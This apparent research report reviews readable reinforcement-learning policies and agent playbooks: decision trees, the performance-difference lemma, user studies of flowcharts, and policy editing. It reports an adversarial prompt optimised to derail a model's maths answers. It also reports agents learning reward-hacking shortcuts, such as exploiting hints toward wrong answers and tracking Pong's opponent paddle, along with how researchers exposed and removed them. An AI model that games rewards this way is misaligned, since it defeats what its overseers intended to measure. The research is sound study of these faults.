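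The method keeps the blocks with a positive effect. On fresh practice tasks across 19 settings, the shortened playbooks had an average success of 66.9, compared with 55.5 for whole playbooks and 54.1 for no playbook. The advantage was largest for some playbooks that had grown for a long time. In one such case, a selection with 31% of the text scored 84.9, while whole playbooks scored 46.6. The goals of brevity and completeness conflict less when the cuts remove whole entries whose effects have been measured.

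### The sentences are not the whole policy

The text of a decision tree fully specifies the policy. If someone changes one leaf, only the states that end at that leaf get a different action, and a reader can tell in advance which action it will be. A language model interprets the rules, fills gaps and resolves conflicts using billions of weights that nobody has read, so two agents with identical rulebooks can have different policies.

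The GEPA results show how much the model contributes. Agrawal and colleagues gave the prompts learned with Qwen3 8B to another model, GPT-4.1 Mini:

| Benchmark | Qwen3 8B, before and after | GPT-4.1 Mini, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 → 62.3 | 38.0 → 65.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 → 32.0 | 49.3 → 52.7 |

On HotpotQA, the prompt text raised both models' scores by at least 20 points, so it contains much of the information the agent needs. On the AIME mathematics problems, it raised scores by 3 to 5 points, while swapping the model raised them by about 21, so the AIME prompt alone explains little about how the agent solves the problems.

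Sentences can also affect a model in ways that a reader couldn't predict from their meaning. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find a prompt that lowered the score without contradicting the task. It inserted trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins between the ordinary instructions. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because it copied the placeholder "&lt;final answer&gt;" instead of filling in its answer.

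### Deleting and reversing rules

The way to find out whether a rule governs behaviour is to change it and watch what the agent does. Deletion alone is ambiguous, because a capable model may follow a sensible rule whether or not anyone has written it down. Reversing the rule helps to separate the cases:

| Behaviour after deleting the rule | Behaviour after reversing it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
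| Changes | Changes | The rule governs the behaviour |
| Stays the same | Changes | The model reads the rule but would have acted that way anyway |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The model ignores the rule, or its own habits are stronger |
| Changes | Stays the same | The presence of some text matters, but not its meaning |

Language models often choose their words partly at random, so each version needs several runs.

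In the broadest experiment of this kind, *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ExpeL, Dynamic Cheatsheet and two other systems on nine benchmarks. They emptied the learned rules, garbled them, or replaced them with strings of symbols or with irrelevant remarks such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion". Performance hardly changed on most tasks. It usually fell much more when they tampered with full records of past attempts.

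One of the systems, ReasoningBank, gives the agent rules but no full records. Removing the rules lowered success on web tasks, but replacing them with symbols or irrelevant text made little difference. This result resembles the last row of the table, so a higher score does not prove that the agent uses the rules.

These results probably understate somewhat how much rules influence an agent. Zhao, Wang and colleagues mainly measured success, so a rule could have changed the agent's actions without changing the outcome. Many of the learned rules were also generic and covered things a good model does unprompted, such as refining a search that returns unrelated results.

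Specific rules that go against a model's habits can have large effects. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) planted three wrong rules in the playbook of a small Qwen model. A rule to round results to the nearest ten cut its arithmetic accuracy from 80% to 27%, and a rule to write counts in words cut its counting score from 90% to 0%. The model did not follow the third rule, which prescribed the wording of answers to navigation questions, although that rule looks no harder to follow than the other two.

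Biddulph and Carroll ran the deletion test on rules that an optimiser, GEPA, had learned. In one of their environments, half of the multiple-choice questions included a hint at a wrong answer, and the agent was rewarded for giving that answer. GEPA's prompts typically described the trick explicitly. A language model then deleted those lines after being told which behaviour to remove. Across the three environments, the agent cheated less and did better at the intended task. In most of these runs, the optimiser was explicitly asked to look for such tricks, so prompts from ordinary runs may describe them less openly.

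A language model may follow a rule in only some of the cases it covers, even when the rule clearly affects its behavior. In tests by Pham and colleagues, adding rules like "always give a non-empty answer" to the prompt raised the share of tasks that a model answered, among those that called for no answer, from 37.5% to 69.0%. The model still gave no answer on the other 31% despite the word "always", whereas a decision tree with this rule would have answered every time.

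A rule's wording affects how often a model follows it. *Decision Context* (2026) reports that agents follow direct instructions more consistently than descriptions of past mistakes. It also warns that a rule shown in a case it doesn't fit can turn a correct action into a wrong one, as the rule about non-empty answers did.

A stricter remedy is to turn the sentences into code, so that the model doesn't have to interpret them at each step. *Memento 3* (2026) does this for a rulebook that describes how a game works, not which action to take. A language model writes the rules in plain English, translates them into Python and checks the code against the text. The code must also reproduce every cell of the recorded game screens before a planner may use it. The code's predictions no longer depend on how a model reads the rules, but anyone reading the English version still relies on a language model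 to have translated it accurately.

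## How much task performance does readability cost?

Some of the readable policies described so far lose no performance, but others lose a lot. A decision tree with a single question balances the cart-pole perfectly, while a tree with up to 1,024 leaves earned only 46% of a neural network's return on a walking robot. A size limit only rules out policies, so the best small policy can never outperform the best policy of any size. The best small policy can still outperform a trained network, because training rarely finds the best policy.

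### What a wrong action costs

A formula called the performance-difference lemma connects lost return to individual mistakes. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved it for any two policies. Let V\*(s) be the return that the best policy collects from state s, and Q\*(s, a) the return from taking action a in s and following the best policy afterwards. A simple policy π then falls short of the best one by

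lost return = 1/(1 − γ) × average of [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, π(s))],

where the average covers the states that the simple policy visits, and later visits count less because of discounting.

*Note on Performance Difference Lemma* (Sun, 2021) proves the lemma one step at a time. The proof considers an agent that follows the simple policy π for a while and then switches to the best policy. Delaying the switch by one step in state s reduces the return by V\*(s) − Q\*(s, π(s)), discounted by γ for each step already taken. An agent that never switches follows the simple policy throughout, so its total loss is the sum of these losses. The discounts 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is why the average is multiplied by that factor.

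With γ = 0.99 the factor is 100. If the simple policy errs in 5% of the states it visits and each error costs 0.2, it loses 100 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 1.0. Other combinations give very different results:

| Visited states with an error | Cost of each error | Lost return |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| 5% | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.5% | 20 | 10.0 |

The policy in the last row disagrees with the best policy a hundredth as often as the one in the first row does, but it loses 200 times as much return. The states in which a policy disagrees therefore matter more than how often it disagrees.

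How often a simple copy of a network chooses the same action as the network can be a poor guide to how well the copy plays. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) compares such copies of several networks on Atari games. In Ms. Pac-Man, one copy chose its network's action 82.9% of the time but played badly. In Road Runner, a decision tree chose its network's action only 54.7% of the time and scored slightly higher than the network.

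The formula attributes all the reward lost in a failure to the step that caused it. In cart-pole, the error that lets the pole tip too far to recover accounts for all the reward the agent would have earned afterwards. Later errors lose no further reward, because no action can save the pole. Bastani and colleagues use the term "critical states" for states where one wrong action forfeits all later reward. A small tree can make many errors in other states and still perform well if it acts correctly in the critical ones.

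Choosing the action with the highest Q\* wherever possible can make a small policy worse, because Q\* assumes perfect play afterwards, which a small policy may be unable to deliver. Suppose a shortcut is worth 10 to an agent that plays it perfectly, and a detour is worth 9. If the policy is too small to include the turns along the shortcut, so that the agent would collect only 4 there, it should take the detour and collect 9. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* (2021) raises this objection to solving a hospital's allocation problem exactly and then fitting a tree to the solution, since the best decision today may depend on later decisions that the tree will change.

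The performance lost to readability also depends on where episodes begin. Without a size limit, one policy is best from every starting state, but under a limit, the best policy for one group of starting states may give up performance on another. Garcia, Steimle and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Policies in Hypertension*, prove that this dependence arises for treatment plans that must get more intensive as a patient's health worsens. A plan that loses little performance in one population may therefore lose much more in a sicker one. The paper calls the loss from such a restriction the "price of interpretability" and shows that it never rises when the restriction applies to broad classes of patients and treatments instead of to each one individually.

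### Mazes without a trade-off

For one family of tasks, decision trees need not lose any performance. In *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022) consider an agent that moves one step at a time along the axes of a d-dimensional grid and has to reach a goal around k box-shaped obstacles. They prove that some tree of depth O(log k + 2ᵈ) always takes a shortest path. In a two-dimensional maze, the number of questions per decision therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of obstacles.

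The construction for a flat maze is simple:

1. Extend every edge of every obstacle into a line across the whole maze, and draw two more lines through the goal. The lines divide the maze into rectangles, each either entirely free or entirely blocked.
2. Compute the shortest distance to the goal from every point where two lines cross. There are finitely many of these corners, even if the maze is infinite.
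3. To choose an action, find the agent's rectangle by repeatedly halving the list of vertical lines and then the list of horizontal ones.
4. For each corner of that rectangle, add the distance from the agent to the corner and the distance from the corner to the goal. Head for the corner with the smallest total.

The proof works because any shortest path can be shifted, without getting longer, so that it leaves each rectangle at a corner.

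With 10 obstacles, there are up to 21 lines in each direction, and choosing an action takes about 13 comparisons. With 100 obstacles, it takes about 19, but the number of rectangles grows from 484 to about 40,000. The theorem limits the number of comparisons per action, not the size of the tree, so it helps little if someone wants to read every branch. Mansour and colleagues note that their tree isn't necessarily the shallowest. Neighbouring rectangles that share an action could also often be merged, so particular mazes may have much smaller trees.

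Kohler and colleagues object that the theorem covers trees whose tests use weighted sums of features, and that nobody has checked whether people can read such trees. This objection is fairly weak for a flat maze. The tree finds the rectangle by comparing one coordinate at a time with a number, and it uses weighted sums only at the end, to compare the lengths of two routes. Most people understand "take the shorter route", and the weights are all equal in size. The number of branches makes the tree harder to read than the weighted sums do.

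The proof also assumes that the map is known and that every move succeeds. An extension allows moves to fail with a fixed probability, leaving the agent where it was. The proof doesn't apply to slippery ice, where a move can send the agent sideways into a hole and the shortest path may no longer be the best. The 2ᵈ term is also a problem in higher dimensions. A ten-dimensional box has 1,024 corners, so picking one can take 1,023 comparisons.

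### Is there a trade-off in general?

Cynthia Rudin, one of the three people behind the maze theorem, has long argued that accuracy and readability mostly do not conflict. Rudin and colleagues write that there is "no scientific evidence for a general tradeoff" when one considers the whole process of building a model. Someone who can read a model can find errors in the data or the objective, and fixing them improves the next version. In reinforcement learning, reading the grid-world tree revealed that it lacked a test for the goal.

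The theoretical argument uses the "Rashomon set", the set of all models whose error is within a small margin of the lowest. Suppose this set is large enough to contain some complicated model and every model sufficiently similar to it. If every complicated model has a simple one that is this similar, the set must also contain a simple model. As a rule of thumb, the set is probably large when very different learning methods all reach about the same accuracy. Copying a black box tends to lose accuracy because the copy has to approximate one particular function, whereas a direct search can choose any model in the set.

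Policies can form large sets of this kind, such as the 8,192 shortest-route policies for the grid with one pit. But similarity is a less reliable guide to performance for policies than for classifiers. A classifier that differs from a good one on 0.5% of cases loses at most 0.5 percentage points of accuracy, whereas a policy that differs in 0.5% of the states it visits can lose nearly all of its reward if those states are critical. So the argument applies to policies only if "similar" means that the differences have little effect on performance, and a simple policy that looks close to a good network may not meet that condition.

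Many researchers still assume that readability reduces performance. Dispoto and colleagues, for example, write that people in high-stakes settings often prefer a simpler algorithm "although at the cost of performance". Part of the disagreement is about what "interpretable" means. Rudin and colleagues include any constraint that helps people in a given field, so an image classifier can qualify by comparing parts of a picture with known examples. They concede that there is "almost always" a trade-off between accuracy and sparsity, particularly for extremely small models. That concession matters more here than the general claim because this report is about policies short enough to read. In 2021 they also knew of no general method for deep reinforcement learning that was both readable and high-performing.

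A small tree may score badly because no tree of that size is good or because the program failed to find a good one, and it is useful in practice to know which. The exactly optimised trees in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* came close to the best possible return on most tasks, which suggests that some of the poor scores attributed to the size limit in earlier comparisons were search failures.

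### Forty thousand distilled policies

The broadest measurement of the trade-off is the 2025 comparison by Kohler and colleagues, who distilled existing networks for 16 tasks into linear policies, ordinary decision trees, trees that test weighted sums of inputs, and small networks. The trees had between 4 and 128 nodes, and the largest distilled network had 16 × 16 units. The comparison covered about 35,000 policies for classic control tasks, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games represented as lists of objects.

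After unfolding the policies into plain sequential code, they compared the best one of each kind on return and on their two readability measures, time per action and size in bytes. On the classic tasks, the simple policies almost always matched their teachers. On the robots and Atari games, they fell short on average. Four tasks show how much the results varied:

| Task | Features in the state | Return that counts as solved | Result |
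|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 8 | 200 | A small network gave the best trade-off |
| Half-cheetah | 17 | 3,000 | Some fairly simple policies solved it |
| Pong | 20 | 14 | A tree gave the best trade-off |
| Seaquest | 180 | 2,000 | No simple policy solved it |

On LunarLander, policies could be simplified somewhat without performing worse. No type of policy was the best choice for every task under either of the two measures the researchers used.

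The threshold for solving some of these tasks is low enough that a policy can meet it and still lose most of the return. Kohler and colleagues lowered thresholds that they found too strict, and the half-cheetah network that Ringer and Tokic distilled scored 8,898, almost three times the threshold. The Seaquest result covers a few hundred distilled policies for four Atari games, so it doesn't prove that a readable policy is impossible. Coding agents have since written programs that match neural networks across many Atari games.

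Kohler and colleagues also trained a statistical model to predict the readability scores from properties of the task. The number of state features was the best predictor of time per action, with an importance of 81 out of 100. It was also the best predictor of size in bytes, at 36, followed by how far the teacher's return exceeded the threshold, at 17. Part of this is automatic, because a linear policy grows with the number of features. A linear policy for Seaquest, with 180 features and 18 actions, has 3,258 parameters however easy the game is. The model predicted how simple the good policies were, not how much return they lost, and it was trained on only 16 tasks.

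The LunarLander result shows that the two measures can be poor guides to how easily a person can read a policy. Even a network with two layers of four units needs 64 multiplications to choose one action in LunarLander. A person would need several minutes to work through them with a calculator and would learn little about why the lander fired its engine. Few people would call that network more readable than a tree with 16 questions, even if the network takes up fewer bytes.

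Kohler and colleagues also had a solver answer 500 random questions per task about the networks, such as whether a lander close to the ground could ever push itself downwards. Networks that scored as more readable took less time to verify. This supports using the measures to estimate how easily a computer can check a policy, which is different from how easily a person can read it. Because a person might have to work through a policy at every step, the team also added up the time per action over whole episodes, and the trade-offs stayed the same. Neither measure accounts for whether the features have meaningful names.

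### A large cost on robots

The loss in performance was much larger in a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology. In *Decision Trees vs. Ensembles in Regression-Based Offline RL*, Polenciuc (2025) trained trees only on recordings of three simulated robots. The nine sets of recordings were made by agents of varying skill. The baseline was an ensemble of 1,000 small trees rather than a neural network, but it is also unreadable. Scores are scaled so that 100 is roughly expert performance.

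| Policy | Limit | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Small tree | Depth 3 or 8 leaves | 8.0 |
| Medium tree | Depth 5 or 32 leaves | 10.7 |
| Large tree | Depth 20 and 1,024 leaves | 29.3 |
| Unbounded tree | Depth 30, any number of leaves | 63.6 |
| Ensemble | 1,000 trees of depth 6 | 76.8 |

Trees small enough for a person to realistically audit achieved 10% to 14% of the ensemble's score, and the trees with competitive scores were far too large to audit. Giving each joint its own tree raised the score of large policies from 29.3 to 38.1 but didn't help small ones.

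These figures reflect two handicaps besides readability. The trees learned only from recordings, so they were never corrected in the states their own errors led to. Each leaf also holds one fixed action, so a tree with eight leaves can move a running robot in only eight ways. ORCAID's formulas avoid this limit. Kohler and colleagues cite work from 2018 in which linear policies solved tasks with simulated robots of this kind. For half-cheetah, such a policy has 17 × 6 = 102 weights, which makes it far smaller than a tree with thousands of leaves, though still not easy to read. The thesis is therefore strong evidence against small ordinary trees for this kind of robot, but weaker evidence about simple policies in general.

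The trees are also harder to interpret than their structure suggests. Besides the state, each tree receives the total reward it should still collect, which falls as rewards come in. The same posture can therefore lead to different actions depending on what happened earlier. On one set of recordings, a tree scored 113.5 when the target was 0.90 of the reference return, but 58.6 when it was 0.85. With another random seed, the 0.90 target gave 88.9 and the 0.85 target gave 97.8. Even a reader who knows every branch would have to try both targets to find out which works better.

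### When the cost is low

Three properties of a task make a cheap readable policy more likely.

How much performance a readable policy gives up depends on how many features a good policy needs, which can be far fewer than the task provides. The object list for Breakout has 452 features, presumably most of them for bricks, yet the program that reached the maximum score mostly tracks the ball and the paddle. Extra features make a good small policy harder to find, but one can still exist.

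If V\* − Q\* is small for most actions in most states, a coarse policy loses little performance. An engineer can estimate this before building a tree by running a trained network and recording how much worse the other actions are than the best one in each state. If a small share of the states accounts for most of the possible loss, the tree has to be precise only in those states. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the accuracy of the network's Q-values.

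**Large uniform regions.** A short policy is possible when the same action is good across wide, simply shaped parts of the state space. Cart-pole is a clear case. *ReShap* (2026) prints policies extracted from three networks that had been trained with different algorithms. Each reduces to one weighted sum of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and turning speed, and the sign of the sum decides which way to push. For one of the networks, the sum is

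−0.4875 × position − 0.9811 × speed − 1.09 × angle − turning speed.

Each of the four weights has the same sign in all three policies, so the networks found similar solutions. By the rule of thumb for Rashomon sets, agreement between different methods suggests that a simple policy exists.

None of these properties is enough alone. For example, a machine might show a number from 1 to 1,000 and have two buttons, with the right button for each number chosen at random. The number is the only feature, but a perfect tree needs about 500 leaves. A tree with one leaf is nearly as good if a wrong press does almost no harm, but the full tree is necessary if a wrong press destroys the machine.

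Large regions of the state space often account for most of the return, and small, irregular ones account for the rest. In the mountain car, the velocity rule needs only two regions. A nearly optimal policy is about 23 steps faster because it includes exceptions, such as braking at the right moment. Each exception adds lines, so the last part of the return usually takes the most lines to capture.

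### When the simpler policy does better

The performance-difference formula holds for any two policies, so it can compare the simple policy with the network instead of with the best policy. The simple policy performs better if, in the states it visits, its actions are on average better than those the network would have taken. This can't happen if the network is optimal, but it easily can if the network has learned errors that a small tree is too simple to reproduce. Limiting a model so that it can't fit accidental details is called regularisation.

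Several results fit this explanation. In the Atari comparison with the low-fidelity tree, trees also slightly outscored one of the three networks for Ms. Pac-Man and two of the three for Road Runner. In Polenciuc's thesis, a single tree scored 79.9 on one set of hopping-robot recordings, while the ensemble scored 66.0. On a set of walking-robot recordings, scores fell when the trees could grow to depth 30, a typical sign of overfitting. Pruning has also occasionally raised a tree's score.

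Some of these wins may be smaller than they look. The ensemble's developers reported a score of 72.9 on the hopping-robot recordings, which would halve the single tree's lead. Polenciuc also chose the best of many settings for the trees but tried only one for the ensemble, so the trees had more chances to get a lucky score.

Pong is the most striking case, because only sufficiently simple policies solved it. Kohler and colleagues suggest regularisation as the reason. But their DQN teacher solves Pong and is a much larger network than any of the students, so complexity itself isn't the problem. The more complex students may have been harder to fit with the standard settings the team used for every task. If so, better training would let them match the tree, but matching it wouldn't be a reason to prefer them.

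## Do people understand such policies, and can they correct them?

Leaf counts, size in bytes and processor time are indirect measures of how easily people can understand a policy, so the obvious way to check them is to show policies to people. Researchers have asked people to work out a policy's next action or to follow its rules in a game, and readable policies did well in both kinds of test. There is less evidence that readers can find and fix a policy's faults, and the clearest case comes from researchers who read agents they had trained themselves.

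### Working out the next action

The paper on differentiable trees by Silva and colleagues includes a user study comparing the interpretability of a decision tree, a rule list and a neural network. It reports significant differences (p < 0.001), which means that differences at least this large would occur less than 0.1% of the time if the three forms were equally interpretable.

*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja et al., 2023) measured what readers could do as well as what they preferred. The policies are trees with short formulas in their leaves. For example, one branch of the LunarLander tree applies when the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 and the turning speed is above 0. It sets the main engine to 2.1 × angle + 0.2 and the side engines to 9.8 × angle − 0.5.

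In the study, 34 people worked online with driving policies. Each person saw a policy as a tree, as a paragraph of text and as a neural network. A program generated the paragraph from the tree, writing one passage per leaf that listed the conditions and then the action. Participants were given readings from the car and had to calculate its acceleration and lane change. They did this three times for each form, so the top score per form was six correct answers.

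People answered more questions correctly with the tree or the paragraph than with the network (p < 0.05), and they answered faster (p < 0.001). They also rated the tree and the paragraph as more interpretable on a 13-item questionnaire (p < 0.001). The tree and the paragraph did not differ significantly on any of these measures. The statistical evidence is weaker for accuracy than for the ratings, perhaps only because a score out of six is a coarse measure.

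Practice didn't help. Participants were fastest and most accurate on their first attempt, perhaps because they got tired later or because the first questions came from the start of a drive, when fewer cars were around. Showing them a picture of the traffic didn't help significantly either.

These participants had the policy in front of them and only had to work out one action at a time, which can be much easier than predicting a whole drive. Paleja and colleagues also tested trees and networks of several sizes on a simulated stretch of the I-94 highway in Michigan, and counted unsafe lane changes over ten drives. A lane change was unsafe if the car had too little room in front or behind, or if there was no lane to move into.

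| Policy | Numbers in the policy | Mean return | Unsafe lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with 4 leaves, 1 feature per formula | 33 | 858.6 | 30 |
| Tree with 4 leaves, 2 features per formula | 49 | 910.9 | 0 |
| Tree with 8 leaves, 1 feature per formula | 69 | 871.8 | 9 |
| Largest network | 71,426 | 897.1 | 3 |

The best tree was safer and had a higher return than the largest network. But someone could correctly calculate every action of the tree in the first row without noticing that it keeps making unsafe lane changes. A single leaf doesn't show whether a lane change is safe, because that depends on where the earlier actions have put the car.

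Judging a policy rule by rule has this weakness, but readers can also run the policy. The drives reveal that something is wrong, and the tree shows which of its four leaves led to each unsafe lane change. An engineer who counted the unsafe lane changes made by a network with 71,426 parameters would still not know what to change in it.

### Turning a planning strategy into a flowchart

A harder test of a readable policy is whether people act better when they follow it. Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2020), in *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, ran this test with a planning game. In the game, a monkey climbs a tree by one of six three-step routes. The 12 places it can visit hide gains and losses, and the player can pay $1 to reveal any of them before choosing a route.

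In one version of the game, the first step is worth ±2 or ±4, the second ±4 or ±8, and the third ±24 or ±48, so the tips of the branches matter most. A second version reverses this order, and in a third, every place is worth ±5 or ±10.

The policy here does not move the monkey. It decides which place to reveal next and when to stop looking. Skirzyński and colleagues calculated the best such policy exactly, but nobody could read it as a table, because the hidden rewards alone can be arranged in 4¹² ways, or about 16.8 million. Their program, AI-Interpret, condenses it as follows:

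1. Play 64 games with the best policy, and record each click and what was visible at the time.
2. Describe every click by 14,206 yes-or-no conditions, such as "this place is at the top level and still hidden".
3. Group similar clicks into clusters, and rate how well a short formula can describe each cluster.
4. Search for a logical formula that is true of the clicks the policy makes and false of those it considers worse. The formula may list several alternatives, each with at most five conditions.
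5. Play 100,000 games with the formula, and accept it if it earns about 70% of the original return or more.
6. Otherwise, drop the cluster that is hardest to describe and go back to step 4.

Dropping clusters lets the program leave out policy behavior that its vocabulary can't express, and the test in step 5 prevents it from leaving out anything important. On 12 benchmark problems, AI-Interpret found an acceptable formula in every run, and these formulas achieved 87% of the best return on average. Without step 6, the same search found a formula in only 27% of runs.

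The researchers then translated the conditions into questions by hand and drew them as a flowchart. The player considers a place to reveal and follows the chart to either "click it" or "don't click it". When the tips matter most, the chart amounts to "reveal the tips until you find a 48, then stop". Following it earns 39.17 points per game on average, compared with 39.97 for the best policy. The chart for the third version is more complicated and falls further short of the best policy, earning 7.03 points against 9.33.

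### Do people plan better with the chart?

Skirzyński and colleagues tested each chart on a separate group of people recruited online. The table gives medians. The score is the value of the best route the player had found, minus the cost of the clicks.

| Largest rewards | People without and with the chart | Clicks that agreed with the chart | Score | Best policy's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the tips | 78 and 79 | 46.6% → 74.1% | 33.25 → 36.80 | 39.97 |
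| On the first step | 70 and 76 | 44.7% → 65.7% | 22.85 → 24.45 | 30.14 |
| Equal everywhere | 60 and 59 | 33.5% → 54.0% | 4.00 → 6.20 | 9.33 |

The chart closed about half of the gap between unaided players and the best policy when the tips mattered most, and about two fifths when all places were equal. In the remaining version, the score did not improve significantly (p = 0.14). There the chart tells people to look at the nearest places first, which most people do anyway, so a chart seems to help mainly where intuition is wrong.

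People with a chart earned a bonus for following it, while the others earned a bonus for their score. Some of the rise in agreement may therefore be due to the bonus. The bonus is less likely to explain the better scores, since the people with charts weren't paid for them.

Even with the chart on the screen and money at stake, many people did not follow it closely. In the version with the largest rewards at the tips, 48% of participants had an agreement with the chart above 80%. In the version with equal rewards, only 25% did, although they had gone through a long training session and the researchers had excluded everyone who needed four or more attempts at a quiz.

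A fourth experiment, with 440 people, compared charts with feedback. People in the feedback group learned after the monkey's first move whether it was right, and had to wait if it was wrong. Across the three versions, the median score was 20.10 with a chart and 14.25 with feedback. Again, the chart made no significant difference when the largest rewards were on the first step.

This comparison favours the charts somewhat. People with a chart could look at it throughout, whereas people given feedback had to learn from it, and it was about the monkey's move, not about which places to reveal. The study also did not test whether people still planned better once the chart was gone.

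### Steps instead of a chart

With a chart that only approves or rejects a click, users still have to think of the click themselves. In *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids*, Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues (2022) turned the formulas into instructions for what to do next. Their program uses the recorded games to find the order in which the parts of a formula apply. It joins the parts with words such as "next", "until" and "unless", removes conditions that worsen the description's fit to the games, and uses a dictionary to translate the result into English.

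The first experiment tested whether steps are easier to follow than a chart. Forty-two people received either the chart for the most complicated strategy or a handwritten list of steps for it. With the steps, 85.2% of clicks agreed with the strategy on average, compared with 68.8% with the chart (p = 0.018). People with the steps were also faster, taking 21.0 seconds instead of 31.6.

Paleja and colleagues found no such difference between their tree and their paragraph, probably because the paragraph only restated the tree's branches in words. The steps reorganised the policy so that readers no longer had to check one possible action after another. The benefit therefore seems to come from the order of the instructions, not from replacing a diagram with words.

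The 109 participants in the main experiment did two tasks closer to everyday life and could ignore the advice. In the road trip task, they looked for a cheap route to any city with an airport and paid $10 for each hotel price they looked up. Hotels on the way cost $30 to $45, and airport hotels cost $260 to $380, except for one that cost $20. In the mortgage task, they could reveal up to three interest rates before choosing one of three mortgages. Each rate applied to the first year, the next five years or the 25 years after that.

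For the road trip, the program advised people to look up the most distant hotels first and stop once all of them were known or one had the lowest possible price. For the mortgage, it advised them to do the same with the longest-term rates. Both groups had the same incentive, because everyone could earn a bonus for doing well.

| Result (mean) | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the cheapest mortgage | 46.8% | 80.7% |
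| Road trip score | 237.4 | 276.3 |
| Road trip look-ups that agreed with the strategy | 27.9% | 49.8% |

All three differences are significant. But the distant consequences mattered most in both tasks, and the mortgage with falling rates was always the cheapest. The experiment shows that people can use good advice in a new setting, but not that the same advice would help with a real mortgage.

Programs can also describe the strategies that people already use. Skirzyński, Jain and Lieder (2021), in *Automatic Discovery and Description of Human Planning Strategies*, generated descriptions of four such strategies from records of people's clicks. The descriptions were about as understandable as those that researchers had written after analysing the data by hand.

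### Knowing what to do but not why

A rule specifies what to do but not why, and people can follow it well without knowing the reason. Accurate use of a rule is therefore poor evidence that someone understands it. In their experiment with steps and charts, Becker and colleagues replaced every condition with a colour and did not tell participants that the numbers were rewards. The steps were to click places marked green and orange until a +10 appeared, and then those marked blue and pink. Participants made the right click about 85% of the time without knowing what the clicks were for.

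The missing reason matters when circumstances change. Looking at the tips first is good advice in the first version of the monkey game because the rewards vary most at the tips. In the reversed version, the tips are worth between −4 and 4, and revealing each one still costs a dollar. Revealing tips until a 4 appears would earn less than one point per game on average, while the right chart earns 28.47. People who know the reason for the advice can see that it no longer applies, but they couldn't tell from the rule alone.

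Becker and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say whether their participants gained insight or merely complied. They consider blind obedience unlikely because they presented the instructions as advice, but participants often do what they think an experimenter wants. Future studies could ask people why they followed the advice and test whether they understand it.

In the road trip task, 74.7% of people's early look-ups were of distant hotels when they had found the $20 hotel in the previous round, compared with 23.2% when they had not. They may have learned from finding it to look at distant hotels early. But people who tend to look at distant hotels anyway are also more likely to find the $20 one, which may explain the difference instead.

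A rule can include its reason and still fit in one sentence, as in "Look at the distant hotels first, because their prices vary most." Readers who know the reason can tell when to stop following the rule. Becker and colleagues' program can't write the reason, because it works from a record of what the policy did. A person, or a program with access to the rewards, would have to supply it.

### The Pong agent that watched its opponent

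A reader who knows the task can also use the rules to find faults in the policy. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found one this way in the Atari game Pong. The computer opponent follows the ball, so the height of its paddle is a good clue to the ball's height. An agent can therefore play well by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

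Neural networks trained on Pong learned this shortcut, and their scores did not reveal it. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that influenced a decision, also suggested sensible reasons for the networks' actions. But when the researchers made the opponent invisible while leaving it in the game, the networks could no longer catch the ball.

Delfosse and colleagues noticed the shortcut with agents they call SCoBots, for "successive concept bottleneck agents". These agents have to base every decision on concepts with names:

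1. A program turns the picture into a list of objects with properties such as position and size.
2. Functions chosen by people calculate relations between the objects, such as distance and speed.
3. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these relations.
4. The researchers distil this network into a decision tree, which they can read.

To repair the agent, the researchers removed the vertical distance between the two paddles from the relations it could use and trained it with the others, so it had to rely on features such as the ball's position. They tested for the fault in two altered versions of Pong, one with an invisible opponent and one where the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball, and report that the guided agents had overcome the fault.

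Named concepts also make it easy to change the reward. An engineer can add

extra reward = Σ (weight of a relation) × (value of the relation),

with a negative weight on the distance between the paddle and the ball, for example, so that the agent learns to stay close to the ball. In the game Kangaroo, agents guided by the researchers completed the level, which was the intended goal, 100% of the time.

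Across nine Atari games, the readable SCoBots scored about as well as ordinary deep networks or better. However, they had the advantage of receiving the object lists from the OCAtari software instead of extracting them from the picture. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) describes a later version that learns to find the objects without labels and chooses its actions with a set of rules.

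Making the opponent invisible would have exposed the fault even if nobody could read the policy, but few people would think to try this among the many things a tester could hide or change in a game. The test becomes obvious once someone sees that the agent's choices depend on the opponent's paddle. An importance map is less useful here because it can show that the paddle matters but not why. An agent might have a good reason to look at the paddle, such as aiming the ball away from it.

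Spotting the fault also took knowledge that is not in the tree. The rule "Move up if the opponent's paddle is higher than yours" doesn't look wrong to someone who doesn't know how the opponent works, and it isn't wrong as long as the opponent follows the ball. Delfosse and colleagues are experts who were reading their own agents' policies. They showed that reading a policy can reveal a fault hidden by high scores, but not how often other readers would find one. Participants in the driving and planning studies were not asked to look for faults.

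### Editing the tree itself

The Pong repair changed the agent's vocabulary and then relied on retraining. A reader can also edit a tree directly. Kohler and colleagues designed their 2024 tree programs for this purpose, and edited some of them to correct misaligned behaviour in Atari games. Paleja and colleagues suggest that their trees could help engineers detect anomalies and adjust thresholds, but they did not test this with their participants.

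A direct edit takes effect at once, but its consequences are hard to predict because the new action leads the agent to states it may rarely have visited. The branches that handle those states may be poor without anyone having noticed.

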